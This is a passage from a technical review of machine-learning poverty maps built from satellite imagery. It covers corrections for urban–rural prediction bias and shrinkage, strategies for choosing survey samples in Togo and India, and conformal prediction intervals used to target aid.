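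Country 2 has a poor town, D. The original map correctly selects A, B and D. Its village predictions are still 5 points too high on average and its town predictions 5 points too low, so the shift lowers the village predictions and raises the town predictions. Village C then replaces D, although C is 15 points richer.

Each of the ten real countries behaved like one of these two cases. Predicted rural wealth was too high on average in all ten, so shifting the averages increased the rural share of aid. This often brought the share closer to the one based on survey data. But in the Philippines and the United States, the original map already selected too many rural places, and the shift can make that worse. In Mexico, the shift moved the rural share from 1.7 percentage points too low to too high. An agency should therefore compare the rural share its map selects with the share based on survey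 data before it shifts the averages.

The national rank correlation rose by at most 0.02. Within a group it cannot change at all, because the whole group shifts together.

### Separate cut-offs for towns and villages

Selection threshold calibration does not change the predictions but sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural places. The analyst finds the share of each group that falls among the poorest fifth in the training survey, then selects that share of the group, starting with the lowest predictions.

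For the Philippines, the published shares imply roughly these numbers if the programme covered all 1,213 surveyed clusters:

| | Rural clusters | Urban clusters |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 776 | 437 |
| Selected by the original map | 227 | 16 |
| Among the poorest fifth in the survey | 219 | 24 |
| Share to select with separate cut-offs | 28% | 5.4% |

With separate cut-offs, the programme would drop the eight selected rural clusters with the highest predicted wealth and add the next eight urban ones. In country 2 above, the same method correctly selects two villages and one town.

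When Aiken and colleagues used the true urban and rural labels, this method gave a rural share of aid statistically indistinguishable from the survey-based share in every country. They note that this was expected because each random split gave the training and test places similar distributions of wealth. The right shares might be quite different ten years after a survey, or in a country that never had one.

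The method corrects the urban-rural balance but doesn't make the map much better at finding poor places. In Peru, where the original error in the rural share was largest, it would replace about 5% of the selected places. Even if every replacement were correct, the exclusion error would fall by only about 5 percentage points, and it started at 29% or higher in every country in the study.

### When the urban and rural labels are guesses

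Separate cut-offs and mean recalibration both need an urban or rural label for every place on the map. Aiken and colleagues repeated both adjustments with labels that a second model had predicted from the satellite images. With these labels, separate cut-offs brought no improvement, and mean recalibration brought no significant improvement in most countries.

The predicted labels were not especially bad. The model scored a randomly chosen urban place as more urban than a randomly chosen rural one between 79% of the time (in Mexico) and 99% of the time (in the United States). The problem is probably that the errors fall on the places whose predictions most need correcting.

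In the invented country used to explain shrinkage, for example, one in ten villages looks like a town. The wealth model predicts +0.64 for such a village, although villages average −0.8. With true labels, mean recalibration lowers all village predictions by 0.29, so this one falls to +0.35. With guessed labels, the village counts as a town, so its prediction rises to +0.93. Guessing the labels moves all places that look rural down and all that look urban up, so the two groups stay in the same order and the programme selects the same places as before.

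Aiken and colleagues suggest that global maps of urban and rural areas might supply the missing labels, but they did not test any. A map made from images similar to those used for the predictions could repeat the same mistakes, and census labels may be out of date.

### Undoing shrinkage with a straight line

Other corrections try to reverse shrinkage directly. In their 2025 paper on debiasing predictions, Pettersson and colleagues wanted one wealth map that many research teams could use to measure the effects of aid. If a project raises wealth by 10 points and the map shrinks every difference by a fifth, researchers using the map will measure an effect of 8 points.

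Their linear calibration assumes that

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m + e

where k is the slope, m is a constant and e is an error that averages zero. The analyst estimates k and m by regressing predictions on surveyed wealth in clusters that the model did not train on, and then reverses the line:

corrected wealth = (predicted wealth − m) ÷ k

In their African data, k averaged 0.79 and mean wealth was about 33 on the 100-point index, which makes m about 7 if the predictions have the right average. A village with true wealth of 13 would typically get a prediction of 17.3, which the correction returns to (17.3 − 7) ÷ 0.79 = 13.

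The correction applies the same increasing linear formula to every place's prediction, so it does not change their ranking. A programme for the poorest fifth would therefore select the same villages, but one with a fixed wealth cutoff would select more, because a cutoff of 20 on the corrected predictions is equivalent to a cutoff of 22.8 on the original ones.

### Better regional averages, worse single villages

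Dividing by k also enlarges the random error in each prediction. For an ideal model, where k equals R-squared, the corrected predictions have

new R-squared = 2 − 1 ÷ old R-squared

The correction lowers an R-squared of 0.75 to 0.67. If the model explains only 31% of the variation among villages, as in an earlier example, correcting the villages separately lowers their R-squared to about −1.2. Predicting the rural average for every village would then be more accurate.

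Averaging over many places cancels out random errors but not shrinkage. The next table gives typical errors for groups of clusters whose true wealth is 19 points below average, which is one standard deviation in the African data. It assumes an ideal model with an R-squared of 0.75 and independent errors.

| Clusters averaged | Typical error before correction | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|
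| 1 | 9.5 points | 11.0 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 4.8 points | 1.1 points |

The correction makes the estimate for one village worse but the estimate for a large region much better. The regional improvement would be smaller in practice because neighbouring places tend to have similar errors.

A single calibration line for the whole country can also create an urban–rural bias. Suppose a model correctly predicts the averages for towns (+0.8) and villages (−0.8) but explains only 31% of the variation within each group. Its overall slope is 0.75, so linear calibration moves the village average to −0.8 ÷ 0.75 = −1.07. Villages as a group now look too poor and towns too rich, while the predicted differences among villages are still much too small. Separate lines for towns and villages would avoid the bias, but they need true labels and enough held-out clusters of each kind.

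### Tweedie's correction

Pettersson and colleagues' main proposal adapts a statistical result called Tweedie's formula. It assumes that a prediction is k times true wealth plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and that the noise is unrelated to true wealth. Then

average true wealth at prediction ŷ = (ŷ + σ² × slope of log p(ŷ)) ÷ k

Here p(ŷ) describes how common each predicted value is. The slope of its logarithm is usually positive at the poor end of the scale, where higher predictions are more common, and negative at the rich end, where they are less common. The adjustment can therefore vary along the scale, whereas linear calibration uses one line throughout.

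The sign of the formula's second term should be checked before the formula is used. The experiments set k to 1 to isolate the effect of this term. With a plus sign, the formula then moves low predictions up towards the common values, which adds to the shrinkage. For example, suppose true wealth has a variance of 1, the predictions a variance of 0.75 and the errors a variance of 0.25. A place with true wealth of −1 typically gets a prediction of −0.75, where the slope of the predictions' log density is +1 if their distribution is bell-shaped. Adding the error variance times the slope (0.25 × 1) gives −0.50, while subtracting it gives the true value of −1. The paper reports that regions with overestimated wealth moved down, so the term was presumably subtracted when its results were calculated. For a bell-shaped distribution, subtracting gives the same answer as linear calibration.

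The correction reportedly improved predictions for large areas. Across second-level administrative regions, roughly districts, the slope of predicted on surveyed averages rose from 0.83 to 0.90, and the average error fell from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 clusters, the corrected slope was 0.99, so almost no shrinkage remained. The slope in smaller regions may be lower partly because survey averages over a few clusters are noisy, and noise in surveyed wealth also lowers the slope.

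Few districts have 100 surveyed clusters. This limits testing the correction more than using it, because a finished map can average over hundreds of grid squares in a district.

Pettersson and colleagues also calculated the wealth gap between villages in regions with an aid project and villages elsewhere, for each of 29 combinations of funder and aid sector, such as World Bank health projects. Tweedie's correction reduced the average error in this gap from 0.69 to 0.57 points. In simulated data with known effects, the slope of estimated effects on true effects (ideally 1) was 0.54 without correction, 1.01 with linear calibration and 0.995 with Tweedie's correction. Linear calibration, the simpler method, was therefore nearly as good in the simulation.

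None of these results are given separately for towns and villages. Tweedie's correction, like linear calibration, depends only on the prediction, so two villages with the same predicted wealth still get the same estimate after correction, even if their actual wealth differs.

### Adding a few new labels

Both shrinkage corrections reuse old survey data. Vadlamani and colleagues instead assume that an agency can survey a few places in the country it wants to map. An existing method, prediction-powered inference, uses those places to correct the national average:

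estimate = average prediction everywhere + average of (surveyed − predicted) in the new places

In the ten held-out African countries described earlier, the average prediction was 0.115. If new interviews showed that predictions were too high by 0.16 on average, subtracting that error would give an estimate of −0.045, close to the true average of −0.049.

Transfer calibration adds an earlier step, which uses the new labels to learn how the model's errors vary with the features of a place and adjusts every prediction accordingly. The analyst splits the labels into several parts so that each correction is checked on clusters that were not used to fit it. With 200 labelled clusters, the squared error of the estimated average was 26% of the squared error from averaging those clusters alone, compared with 31% for a tuned version of the existing method. An agency would need about 770 labelled clusters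 to match transfer calibration without a model.

The gain over the existing method is modest and applies to the average wealth of all ten countries together. The study does not report separate urban and rural averages, though the same calculation could produce them if the agency surveyed enough places of each kind.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

Training can also aim for something other than the lowest average error. Reweighting might count mistakes in villages three times as much as mistakes in towns. Worst-group training keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the largest average error. Here are two invented models for a country with equal numbers of urban and rural clusters:

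| Model | Urban error | Rural error | Plain average | Average with rural errors counted three times | Larger of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.325 | 0.34 |

Standard training selects model A because its unweighted average error is lower. Reweighting and worst-group training both select model B, which predicts better for villages but worse for towns.

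These methods help only if fitting the towns made the model's predictions of rural wealth worse than they could have been. They can also favour the wrong group. Rural wealth scores often vary less than urban ones, so rural squared errors may be smaller even when the rural ranking is worse. With the variances from Bolivia's 2003 survey, a model that explains 60% of urban variation and 40% of rural variation would have an average squared error of 0.24 in towns and 0.20 in villages, so worst-group training would concentrate on the towns.

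Koh and colleagues tried worst-group training and two other methods, CORAL and IRM, on PovertyMap, which tests models in African countries absent from their training data. CORAL penalises a network if the averages and correlations of its internal features differ between countries. IRM trains the network to use features that predict wealth in the same way in every country. The last two columns give the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

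| Method | All clusters, new countries | Lower correlation, familiar countries | Lower correlation, new countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| CORAL | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| IRM | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Worst-group training | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

No method beat standard training in new countries. The differences for CORAL and IRM are too small to matter, since scores varied by about 0.06 between folds, but worst-group training did worse in every column. Because the groups in this test were countries, the results provide little evidence about worst-group training with towns and villages as the groups. Koh and colleagues did not test urban–rural reweighting on this dataset.

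### Adding images without labels

Satellite images exist for every country, so a model could be prepared for a country without a survey by learning from unlabelled images. Sagawa and colleagues gave several methods for doing this roughly 55,000 unlabelled images from the test countries and tuned each method separately. All scores below are again the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

| Method | Use of unlabelled images | Familiar countries | New countries |
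|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | None | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Standard, randomly altered images | None | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| SwAV | Learns features by grouping similar images before training on wealth | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Noisy Student | Trains a new model on an earlier model's predictions | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| CORAL | Makes features from training and test countries alike | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| DANN | Penalises features that reveal whether an image is from a training or test country | 0.50 | 0.33 |
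| FixMatch | Trains on its own predictions as it goes | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Some of these methods did well on other tasks in the same study. Noisy Student and SwAV, for example, improved the recognition of tumours and land use. Sagawa and colleagues note that researchers have mostly developed such methods for sorting ordinary photographs into categories, while PovertyMap involves predicting a number from images with extra channels that a normal camera does not record.

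In poverty mapping, CORAL and DANN may erase part of what the model needs to predict, because they push the features of different countries together even though average wealth differs between countries. Methods that train on a model's own predictions also reproduce its shrinkage. If the earlier model predicts 17 for villages whose true wealth is 13, the next model is trained to predict 17 for them.

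More recent work has not filled the gap. Vadlamani and colleagues' network, from September 2026, reached an overall correlation of 0.830 in new countries, compared with 0.78 in the original benchmark, but it was tested on a single split of the countries, without separate urban and rural scores. Of the published urban and rural scores cited here, the highest in new countries is 0.50, from standard training. Including labelled clusters from the test countries in training, without enlarging the training set, raised Koh and colleagues' rural correlation from 0.46 to 0.60.

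### Hiding urban and rural cues from the model

*Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery* (Zhang and Chunara, 2024) reports more success with a different task, in which models label each pixel of an image as road, building, forest or another type of land cover. The models recognised straight, paved roads with lane markings well but often missed curved or sandy roads, which are more common in rural areas.

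Their method, FairDCL, changes the stage in which a network learns from unlabelled images. Standard contrastive learning makes two altered copies of an image, for example by changing the colours, and trains the network to match the copies to each other among many other images. FairDCL adds small auxiliary networks that try to detect from the features whether an image is urban or rural. The main network then minimises

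matching error + α × (information about urban or rural status in the features)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies at several layers of the network, because penalising only the final output left urban–rural information in earlier layers. Afterwards the researchers froze the network and used labelled images to train a second model that assigns the land-cover types.

They tested it on detailed images of three Chinese cities, using about 5,800 urban and 5,600 rural image tiles for the first stage. They also tested it on coarser images of Slovenia, with 1,760 urban and 1,996 rural tiles in total. To score each type of land cover, they divided the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number given that label by the model, the true map or both. They calculated the gap as the difference between the average urban and rural scores, divided by the lower of the two.

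| | China: standard | China: FairDCL | Slovenia: standard | Slovenia: FairDCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban–rural gap | 16.5% | 12.7% | 15.0% | 7.6% |
| Score of the weaker group | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Average score | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.220 | 0.225 |

FairDCL narrowed the urban-rural gap by about a quarter in China and by half in Slovenia, with no loss of average accuracy. The weaker group's score rose by only about 0.01 in both places, so the large relative reduction in the gap reflects a small absolute improvement. When Zhang and Chunara removed urban or rural tiles until one group had about twice as many as the other, FairDCL still had the smallest gap of the methods they compared.

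Removing urban–rural information from the image features might hurt a wealth model more than a land-cover model. A land-cover model can ignore whether an image is urban because a road is classified as a road in either setting, but in countries such as Honduras, wealth depends heavily on whether a place is urban. An analyst could then give the wealth model the true urban–rural label as a separate input, but Zhang and Chunara did not test this or any other prediction of wealth.

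### New image features and neighbouring places

If images show too little about poverty within towns and within villages, better features or other kinds of data might help where new training rules have not. Pettersson and Daoud used AlphaEarth, Google's ready-made set of 64 numbers for each location. Their data for the whole study took up 45.6 megabytes, compared with an estimated 51.5 gigabytes for raw Sentinel-2 satellite images, and every model finished training within 15 minutes on one specialised processor.

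They combined these numbers with a graph network, which links nearby places and mixes each place's features with those of its neighbours before predicting wealth. Besides the surveyed clusters, they had locations for more than 167,000 settlements without wealth labels.

| Model | R-squared | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth numbers for each cluster alone | 0.546 | 8.66 points |
| Clusters linked to other clusters within 100 km | 0.546 | 8.68 points |
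| Clusters and other settlements linked together | 0.546 | 8.59 points |
| Each cluster linked only to settlements that could be its true location | 0.569 | 8.35 points |

Linking places across long distances barely improved predictions. The small gain in the last row probably comes from better information about the area around a displaced cluster, although it is within the normal variation between test folds. The spatial regressions in East Africa, which also learn from nearby places, had similarly little effect where models were weakest.

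The test was also easier than a test on new countries. Pettersson and Daoud held back whole surveys, but a model tested on Kenya's 2022 survey had trained on Kenya's 2020 malaria survey, and one tested on Nigeria's 2018 survey had trained on the country's 2021 survey. They report a single score for urban and rural places combined.

### Combining images with tables and phone records

Tabular data, such as road lengths, distances to phone masts and population counts, may work better than images in villages. An earlier study led by Espín-Noboa found that image models were best at identifying the wealthiest areas and that tabular data were more effective in rural regions, according to a summary in *A Comparative Analysis of Wealth Index Predictions in Africa* (Karsai, Kertész and Espín-Noboa, 2024).

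Their choice of models fits that pattern. For each of six countries, they retrained three versions, one on images, one on tables and one on both, and kept the one with the lowest error. This was the tables-only version in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Uganda and Rwanda, and the combined version in Gabon and South Africa, the two richest of the six.

Wealth maps that combine images with other data can still disagree. Karsai and colleagues compared their map of this kind with Lee and Braithwaite's. Both teams had trained on the same surveys in Uganda, but Lee and Braithwaite's map put the country's average wealth at 22 on the 100-point index, while Karsai and colleagues' map put it at 42. The lower figure is much closer to the average of about 25 for Ugandan clusters in Pettersson and colleagues' survey data. Predicted wealth on Karsai and colleagues' map also had a standard deviation of only 5 points,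 compared with 13.5 among those surveyed clusters, so the map may have severely understated the differences between places. The comparison is by country and does not show which map is more accurate in towns or in villages.

In Sri Lanka, combining sources helped considerably. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* gives the share of the poorest places that each set of inputs identified with the same type of model, a random forest:

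| Inputs | Poorest 25 large divisions | Poorest 100 small areas | Poorest 500 small areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records, satellite tables and image features | 86% | 55% | 65% |
| Satellite tables only | 69% | 44% | 51% |
| Phone records only | 67% | 34% | 49% |

The study did not test the image features alone, so the gain could come mostly from joining phone records to the satellite tables. The gain also depended on the model. A single decision tree found 60% of the poorest 500 small areas whether it used the combined data or only the satellite tables.

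This is the only one of the studies of richer inputs that reports urban and rural correlations separately. It does not break them down by data source, so it is unclear whether adding phone records and images narrowed or widened the urban-rural gap.

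## Choosing where to collect new data

An agency with money for more interviews can use them to train a better model. It can also survey the places where predictions are too uncertain to act on and use the answers to make decisions there. For training, simulations suggest that reaching new regions matters more than the exact rule for choosing places. Surveying the uncertain places can limit the share of poor places that a programme misses across the whole country, but not separately for towns and villages.

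### A farm survey in Togo

About 70% of people in Togo work in farming. The Ministry of Agriculture surveys about 2,000 households each year to monitor crop yields, pest damage and the spread of farmland into protected areas, and it wants to train a satellite model to map these conditions nationwide. Its next survey has a small budget for extra households. *Mapping on a Budget*, a study by researchers in the United States and at the Togo Data Lab, compares ways of choosing these extra households.

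The ministry has to choose all the households before fieldwork starts, so it can't use early results to decide where to go next. Remote places also cost more to visit. Nobody can calculate exactly how accurate a model would be after training on a particular sample, so the researchers score each possible sample with a simpler formula:

score = −λ × Σ (γ_g ÷ √n_g) − (1 − λ) ÷ √n

Here γ_g is group g's share of the population, n_g is the number of training examples from that group, and n is the total number of examples. The groups can be regions or sets of places that look alike in satellite images. The first term, which comes from the earlier group-error formula with p = ½, lowers the score when a large group has few examples. The second term lowers the score when the whole sample is small. A computer searches for the sample with the highest score that the budget allows.

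The analyst sets λ between 0 and 1 to balance the two. At λ = 0, only total size counts, so the best plan is to buy the cheapest visits until the money runs out. The September 2025 preprint of *Mapping on a Budget* mistakenly gave this case as λ = 1, and the 2026 published version corrects it.

### What the formula recommends

Suppose that 60% of a country's people are rural, that a rural visit costs twice as much as an urban one, and that λ = 1. One more example from group g raises the score by about γ_g ÷ (2 × n_g^(3/2)), so each extra example from a group helps less than the one before. In the best sample, the last unit of money brings the same gain in villages as in towns, because otherwise the agency could do better by moving money from one to the other. If c_g is the cost of a visit, this means that

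n_g is proportional to (γ_g ÷ c_g)^(2/3)

The number of rural examples for each urban one is then

((0.6 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 1))^(2/3) = 0.75^(2/3) ≈ 0.83

If the visits cost the same, the ratio is 1.5^(2/3), or about 1.31. This is still below the population ratio of 1.5, so the smaller group gets slightly more than its proportional share.

Rolf and colleagues earlier proved a version of this result without costs. In their version, the power is 1/(p + 1), and each group's population share is multiplied by σ², which measures how strongly the group's error depends on its own examples. The scoring formula leaves out σ², which amounts to assuming it is the same for every group. If σ² were twice as large for villages as for towns, the difference would cancel out the doubled cost of rural visits, and the best ratio would return to 1.31.

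With a budget of 1,000, and visits that cost 1 in towns and 2 in villages, the country in this example could choose any of these samples:

| Rule | Urban visits | Rural visits |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 377 | 311 |
| λ = 0.5 | 455 | 273 |
| λ = 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Same ratio as the population | 250 | 375 |

The study's main results use λ = 0.5. In this example, that setting makes the part of the rural error that depends on rural examples 17% larger than it would be with a sample that matched the population's urban-rural ratio. This happens because the formula is designed to maximise average accuracy, and money spent on urban examples reduces the urban error by more than the same money would reduce the rural error. An agency that needs a map for a rural programme therefore can't rely on the formula for good rural predictions.

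The preprint notes that the method could instead aim for accuracy in particular sub-regions. Rolf and colleagues pursued a related goal with their book reviews, choosing the mix of genres that would minimise the larger of the two groups' predicted errors. Compared with equal or population shares, this lowered the larger error without raising the average error. But the recommended mix varied widely between small pilot samples.

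### Simulated surveys in Togo and India

The ministry's survey is too sparse to test these methods, so the researchers used 23,683 points on a 1 km grid of Togo and predicted soil acidity using data from a soil survey. For India, they used the village and town consumption data from the ten-country study by Aiken and colleagues. They simulated a first survey that covered only two of Togo's five regions or ten of India's 28 states. They then added clusters, which cost more in new regions or states, and tested each model on places across the country.

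The table gives the average R-squared over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs. Before any additions, the average was 0.09 ± 0.12 in Togo and 0.13 ± 0.06 in India.

| Choice of extra clusters | Togo, budget 100 | Togo, budget 1,000 | India, budget 1,000 | India, budget 2,000 | India, budget 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in regions already surveyed | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | Not possible |
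| As many as the budget allows | 0.08 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |
| At random, ignoring cost | 0.13 ± 0.07 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.26 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| Formula, balancing regions or states | 0.08 ± 0.15 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.27 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| Formula, balancing types of image | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.06 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.39 ± 0.02 |

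Many of these ranges overlap, although an average over ten runs is more certain than a single run. With a budget of 1,000 in Togo, balancing image types beat staying in the same regions by 0.08, about 3.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. It beat random clusters by 0.03, about 1.9 standard errors. In India, with the same budget, random clusters beat balancing image types by 0.08. The evidence for going to new regions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for balancing image types once there.

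The standard deviations across the ten runs also understate the uncertainty, because every run started from the same two Togolese regions and ten Indian states. They don't measure how the results would change if the first survey had covered other regions.

Buying as many clusters as possible did badly because the cheapest clusters were in regions that the first survey had already covered. Sample size was also an unreliable guide in American data on population density. When all the training sets were scattered at random, size alone ranked the resulting models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. When the comparison also included samples in tight clusters or based on distance from big cities, the correlation was 0.38 for size and 0.51 for the formula that balances types of image.

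Very high travel costs can reverse this result. Betti and Rolf (2025), in *Balancing Quantity and Representativeness in Constrained Geospatial Dataset Design*, tested an earlier form of the method on images from the United States. When four of eight types of land cost ten times as much to sample as the others, a balanced sample of 316 images predicted population density better than the 1,000 cheapest images (R-squared of 0.53 versus 0.44). When two types cost 50 times as much as the rest, the cheapest images gave the best results.

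In *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) also compared targeted and random sampling, for models that predict poverty from phone data. They used a 2018 survey of 4,595 Togolese households to simulate several rounds of interviews. After each round, they favoured either people whose poverty was hardest to predict or regions where the model did worst. Over 50 simulations, none of these strategies clearly beat random sampling in overall accuracy or in fairness between regions.

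The two studies are compatible because Soman and colleagues sampled only from a survey that already covered the country, so random selection left no region out. They also assumed that every interview cost the same, an assumption that fits phone surveys better than visits to remote villages.

*Mapping on a Budget* recommends that Togo's ministry balance the extra sample it planned for 2026 across types of image. The researchers advise testing the method on related data first, because the annual survey does not measure soil acidity. They do not report accuracy separately for towns and villages. About 94% of the places in the Indian data are rural, so a sample could raise the national score while making urban predictions worse.

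### Prediction intervals

Even with more training data, predictions for many places may be too uncertain to use. The 90% prediction intervals from Pettersson and colleagues' African model are typically almost 29 points wide on the 100-point wealth index. An interval of that width centred on the average runs from 18.1 to 46.8 and includes about 40% of surveyed neighbourhoods. Households at the low end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the high end have televisions and refrigerators.

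To produce the intervals, the researchers trained a network to predict percentiles as well as a middle value. For the 5th percentile, training penalises an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This pushes the prediction down until only about one in 20 similar places should be poorer. The penalties are reversed for the 95th percentile, and the two percentiles form a 90% interval. In neighbourhoods the network had not seen, these raw intervals contained the true value only 79.5% of the time.

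Conformal calibration corrects this with a set of surveyed places that played no part in training. For each place, the analyst calculates

score = the larger of (lower end − true wealth) and (true wealth − upper end)

If the interval runs from 20 to 40 and true wealth is 46, the score is 6, because the interval would have to extend 6 points further to include it. If true wealth is 25, the score is −5, because the interval could shrink by 5 points at each end and still include it. With 99 calibration places, the analyst sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 4, every interval on the map grows by 4 points at each end, so the interval from 20 to 40 becomes 16 to 44.

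The method works even if the model is poor, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a new place comes from the same population as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when they are ranked from lowest to highest, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th of the other scores is at least 90%. A worse model has larger scores and therefore wider intervals. After calibration, Pettersson and colleagues' intervals contained the true value in 90.0% of test neighbourhoods.

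### Aid, no aid or a survey

A programme with a fixed wealth line needs to know only which side of the line each place is on. Pettersson and colleagues therefore calibrate separately for the two possible mistakes. Suppose the line is 20 and the programme is willing to miss 5% of poor places. The analyst takes 99 surveyed places below the line and sorts the lower ends of their intervals. If the 95th smallest is 23, the programme rules out a new place only if the lower end of its interval is above 23, so a poor place has at most a 5% chance of being ruled out. The analyst uses the upper ends of intervals for places above the line in a similar way to decide which places are clearly poor, and leaves the rest undecided.

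The table compares this method with simpler ones in the African data, with a line of 20 and a 5% target for each mistake.

| Method | Poor places classed as above the line | Other places classed as below it | Places classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single predictions | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Raw intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard calibrated intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Separate calibration for each mistake | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

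Standard intervals leave more places undecided because they also account for errors that wouldn't change the decision, such as predicting 50 for a place whose true wealth is 80.

The researchers' aid procedure, SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control), gives no aid to places that are clearly above the line, pays places that are clearly below it, and surveys the undecided ones. The agency first chooses the exclusion error it will accept. A computer then tries different standards for paying without a survey, from paying every remaining place to surveying them all. It picks the one with the highest estimated payment:

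payment per recipient = (budget − cost of surveys) ÷ number of places paid

In an invented country, 250 of 1,000 villages are eligible, a survey costs 100 per village, and the budget is 100,000. The first step rules out 500 villages, including 12 eligible ones by mistake. The agency could then treat the other 500 in three ways:

| Choice | Surveys | Villages paid | Payment per village |
|---|---|---|---|
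| Pay all 500 | 0 | 500 | 200 |
| Survey all 500 and pay the eligible ones | 500 | 238 | 210 |
| Pay 150, survey 350 and pay the eligible ones | 350 | 253 | 257 |

The last choice is best, even though 15 of the 150 villages paid without a survey are not eligible.

### How much the simulations save

Pettersson and colleagues simulated SAFE in 17 countries that had completed surveys after 2020, using models trained only on data from other countries. They treated the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods in each country as eligible and varied the permitted exclusion error from 0 to 30%. On average across the countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient than paying everyone, surveying everyone or using standard calibrated intervals. Its results came closer to those achievable with perfect information as the permitted exclusion error rose.

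The researchers show the savings as curves, but some of the benchmarks can be calculated from their assumptions. The budget equals the cost of surveying every neighbourhood once, so surveying them all would leave nothing for aid. With a permitted exclusion error of 5%, the comparison method skips a random 5% of neighbourhoods and spends 95% of the budget on surveys. If a survey costs 100, each eligible neighbourhood gets about 21 under this method. It would get 105 if the programme paid every neighbourhood except a random 5%, and 421 with perfect information.

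SAFE's savings matter most when surveys are expensive compared with the aid, so a larger aid budget would make its advantage over a full survey much smaller. If the invented country had 1,000,000 to spend, surveying 95% of the villages would leave about 3,800 for each eligible one. With SAFE, the best choice would be to survey all 500 villages it hadn't ruled out, which would leave about 4,000 for each eligible village, a gain of roughly 5%.

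The simulations also assume that every survey costs the same. If the undecided villages are remote, following up on them will cost more than assumed, and some may be too dangerous to visit. The procedure also treats each survey result as exact, but a cluster average from about 25 households contains sampling error, so a village just below the line could appear to be above it and lose aid it should receive.

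### An average guarantee can hide one group's losses

The limit on exclusion applies to all eligible places together. Suppose nine in ten eligible places are rural and the programme wrongly rules out 2% of those. It could then wrongly rule out 32% of eligible urban places and still have an overall exclusion error of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

Poor urban neighbourhoods may be at greater risk of exclusion from aid than villages. Maps of the procedure's decisions show that it tends to pay poorer rural areas directly, withhold aid from dense city centres, and call for surveys in many smaller cities. Models that rely on how built-up a place is can overestimate the wealth of poor neighbourhoods in towns. Pettersson and colleagues do not report exclusion separately for urban and rural places, so the size of any gap is unknown.

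*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns that prediction sets may contain the true value less often for some groups than on average, particularly groups the model had few examples of. Calibrating each group separately can solve this, and *With Malice Towards None* (2019) gives a method for building prediction intervals that contain the true value at the target rate in every group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that no method can guarantee this rate for every individual place without further assumptions.

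Calibrating urban and rural places separately requires enough eligible places of each kind. For a 5% limit on exclusion error, each group needs at least 19. With fewer, the programme could not exclude any place in that group and still be sure of meeting the limit. In the Kenyan survey from the ten-country study, the poorest fifth of clusters included about 29 urban ones. The rule for urban places would then depend only on the one with the highest predicted wealth. Even if that survey were a random sample, there would be a 23% chance (0.95^29) that the actual urban exclusion error was above 5%.

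That is possible because the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the agency might have drawn. The result varies less with a larger sample. Kenya's 2022 survey had 1,692 clusters, so its poorest quarter would contain about 423. With that many independent calibration places and a 5% target, the national exclusion error would usually be between about 3% and 7%.

### When calibration places differ from the rest

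Conformal calibration also assumes that the surveyed places and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that the two sets don't differ systematically. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out that standard conformal methods don't apply to surveys with more complex designs than simple random sampling. National surveys have such designs, since they oversample some regions and select households in clusters.

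For example, suppose half of the calibration places are urban, as in the hypothetical country described earlier, but only a fifth of the people live in urban places. If the intervals contain the true value in 94% of urban places and 86% of rural ones, coverage is 90% in the calibration set. Weighted by population, it is 0.2 × 94% + 0.8 × 86% = 87.6%.

*Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) corrects for this by weighting the scores. The analyst still sorts the scores, but adds up their weights until the total reaches 90% instead of counting places. The weights adjust for the survey's design and for changes in the population since the survey. In simulations, coverage was close to the target. The researchers also applied the method to cholesterol levels in the United States.

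Weights cannot correct for every difference between an old survey and a new map. Lee and colleagues assume that the link between the inputs and the outcome stays the same, so their method would not help if metal roofs had become common among poor households since the survey.

Another difficulty is that neighbouring places tend to have similar errors. Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, present a method that accounts for this and identifies regions where prediction intervals may contain the true value too rarely. They applied it to air pollution data from a national monitoring network, so its value for wealth maps is untested.

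Pettersson and colleagues mapped Africa for 2021 on a regular grid, but their calibration data come from older survey clusters with displaced locations. They therefore present the map's intervals as descriptive and do not claim 90% coverage. For a real programme, they recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region where it will operate, repeated as conditions change.

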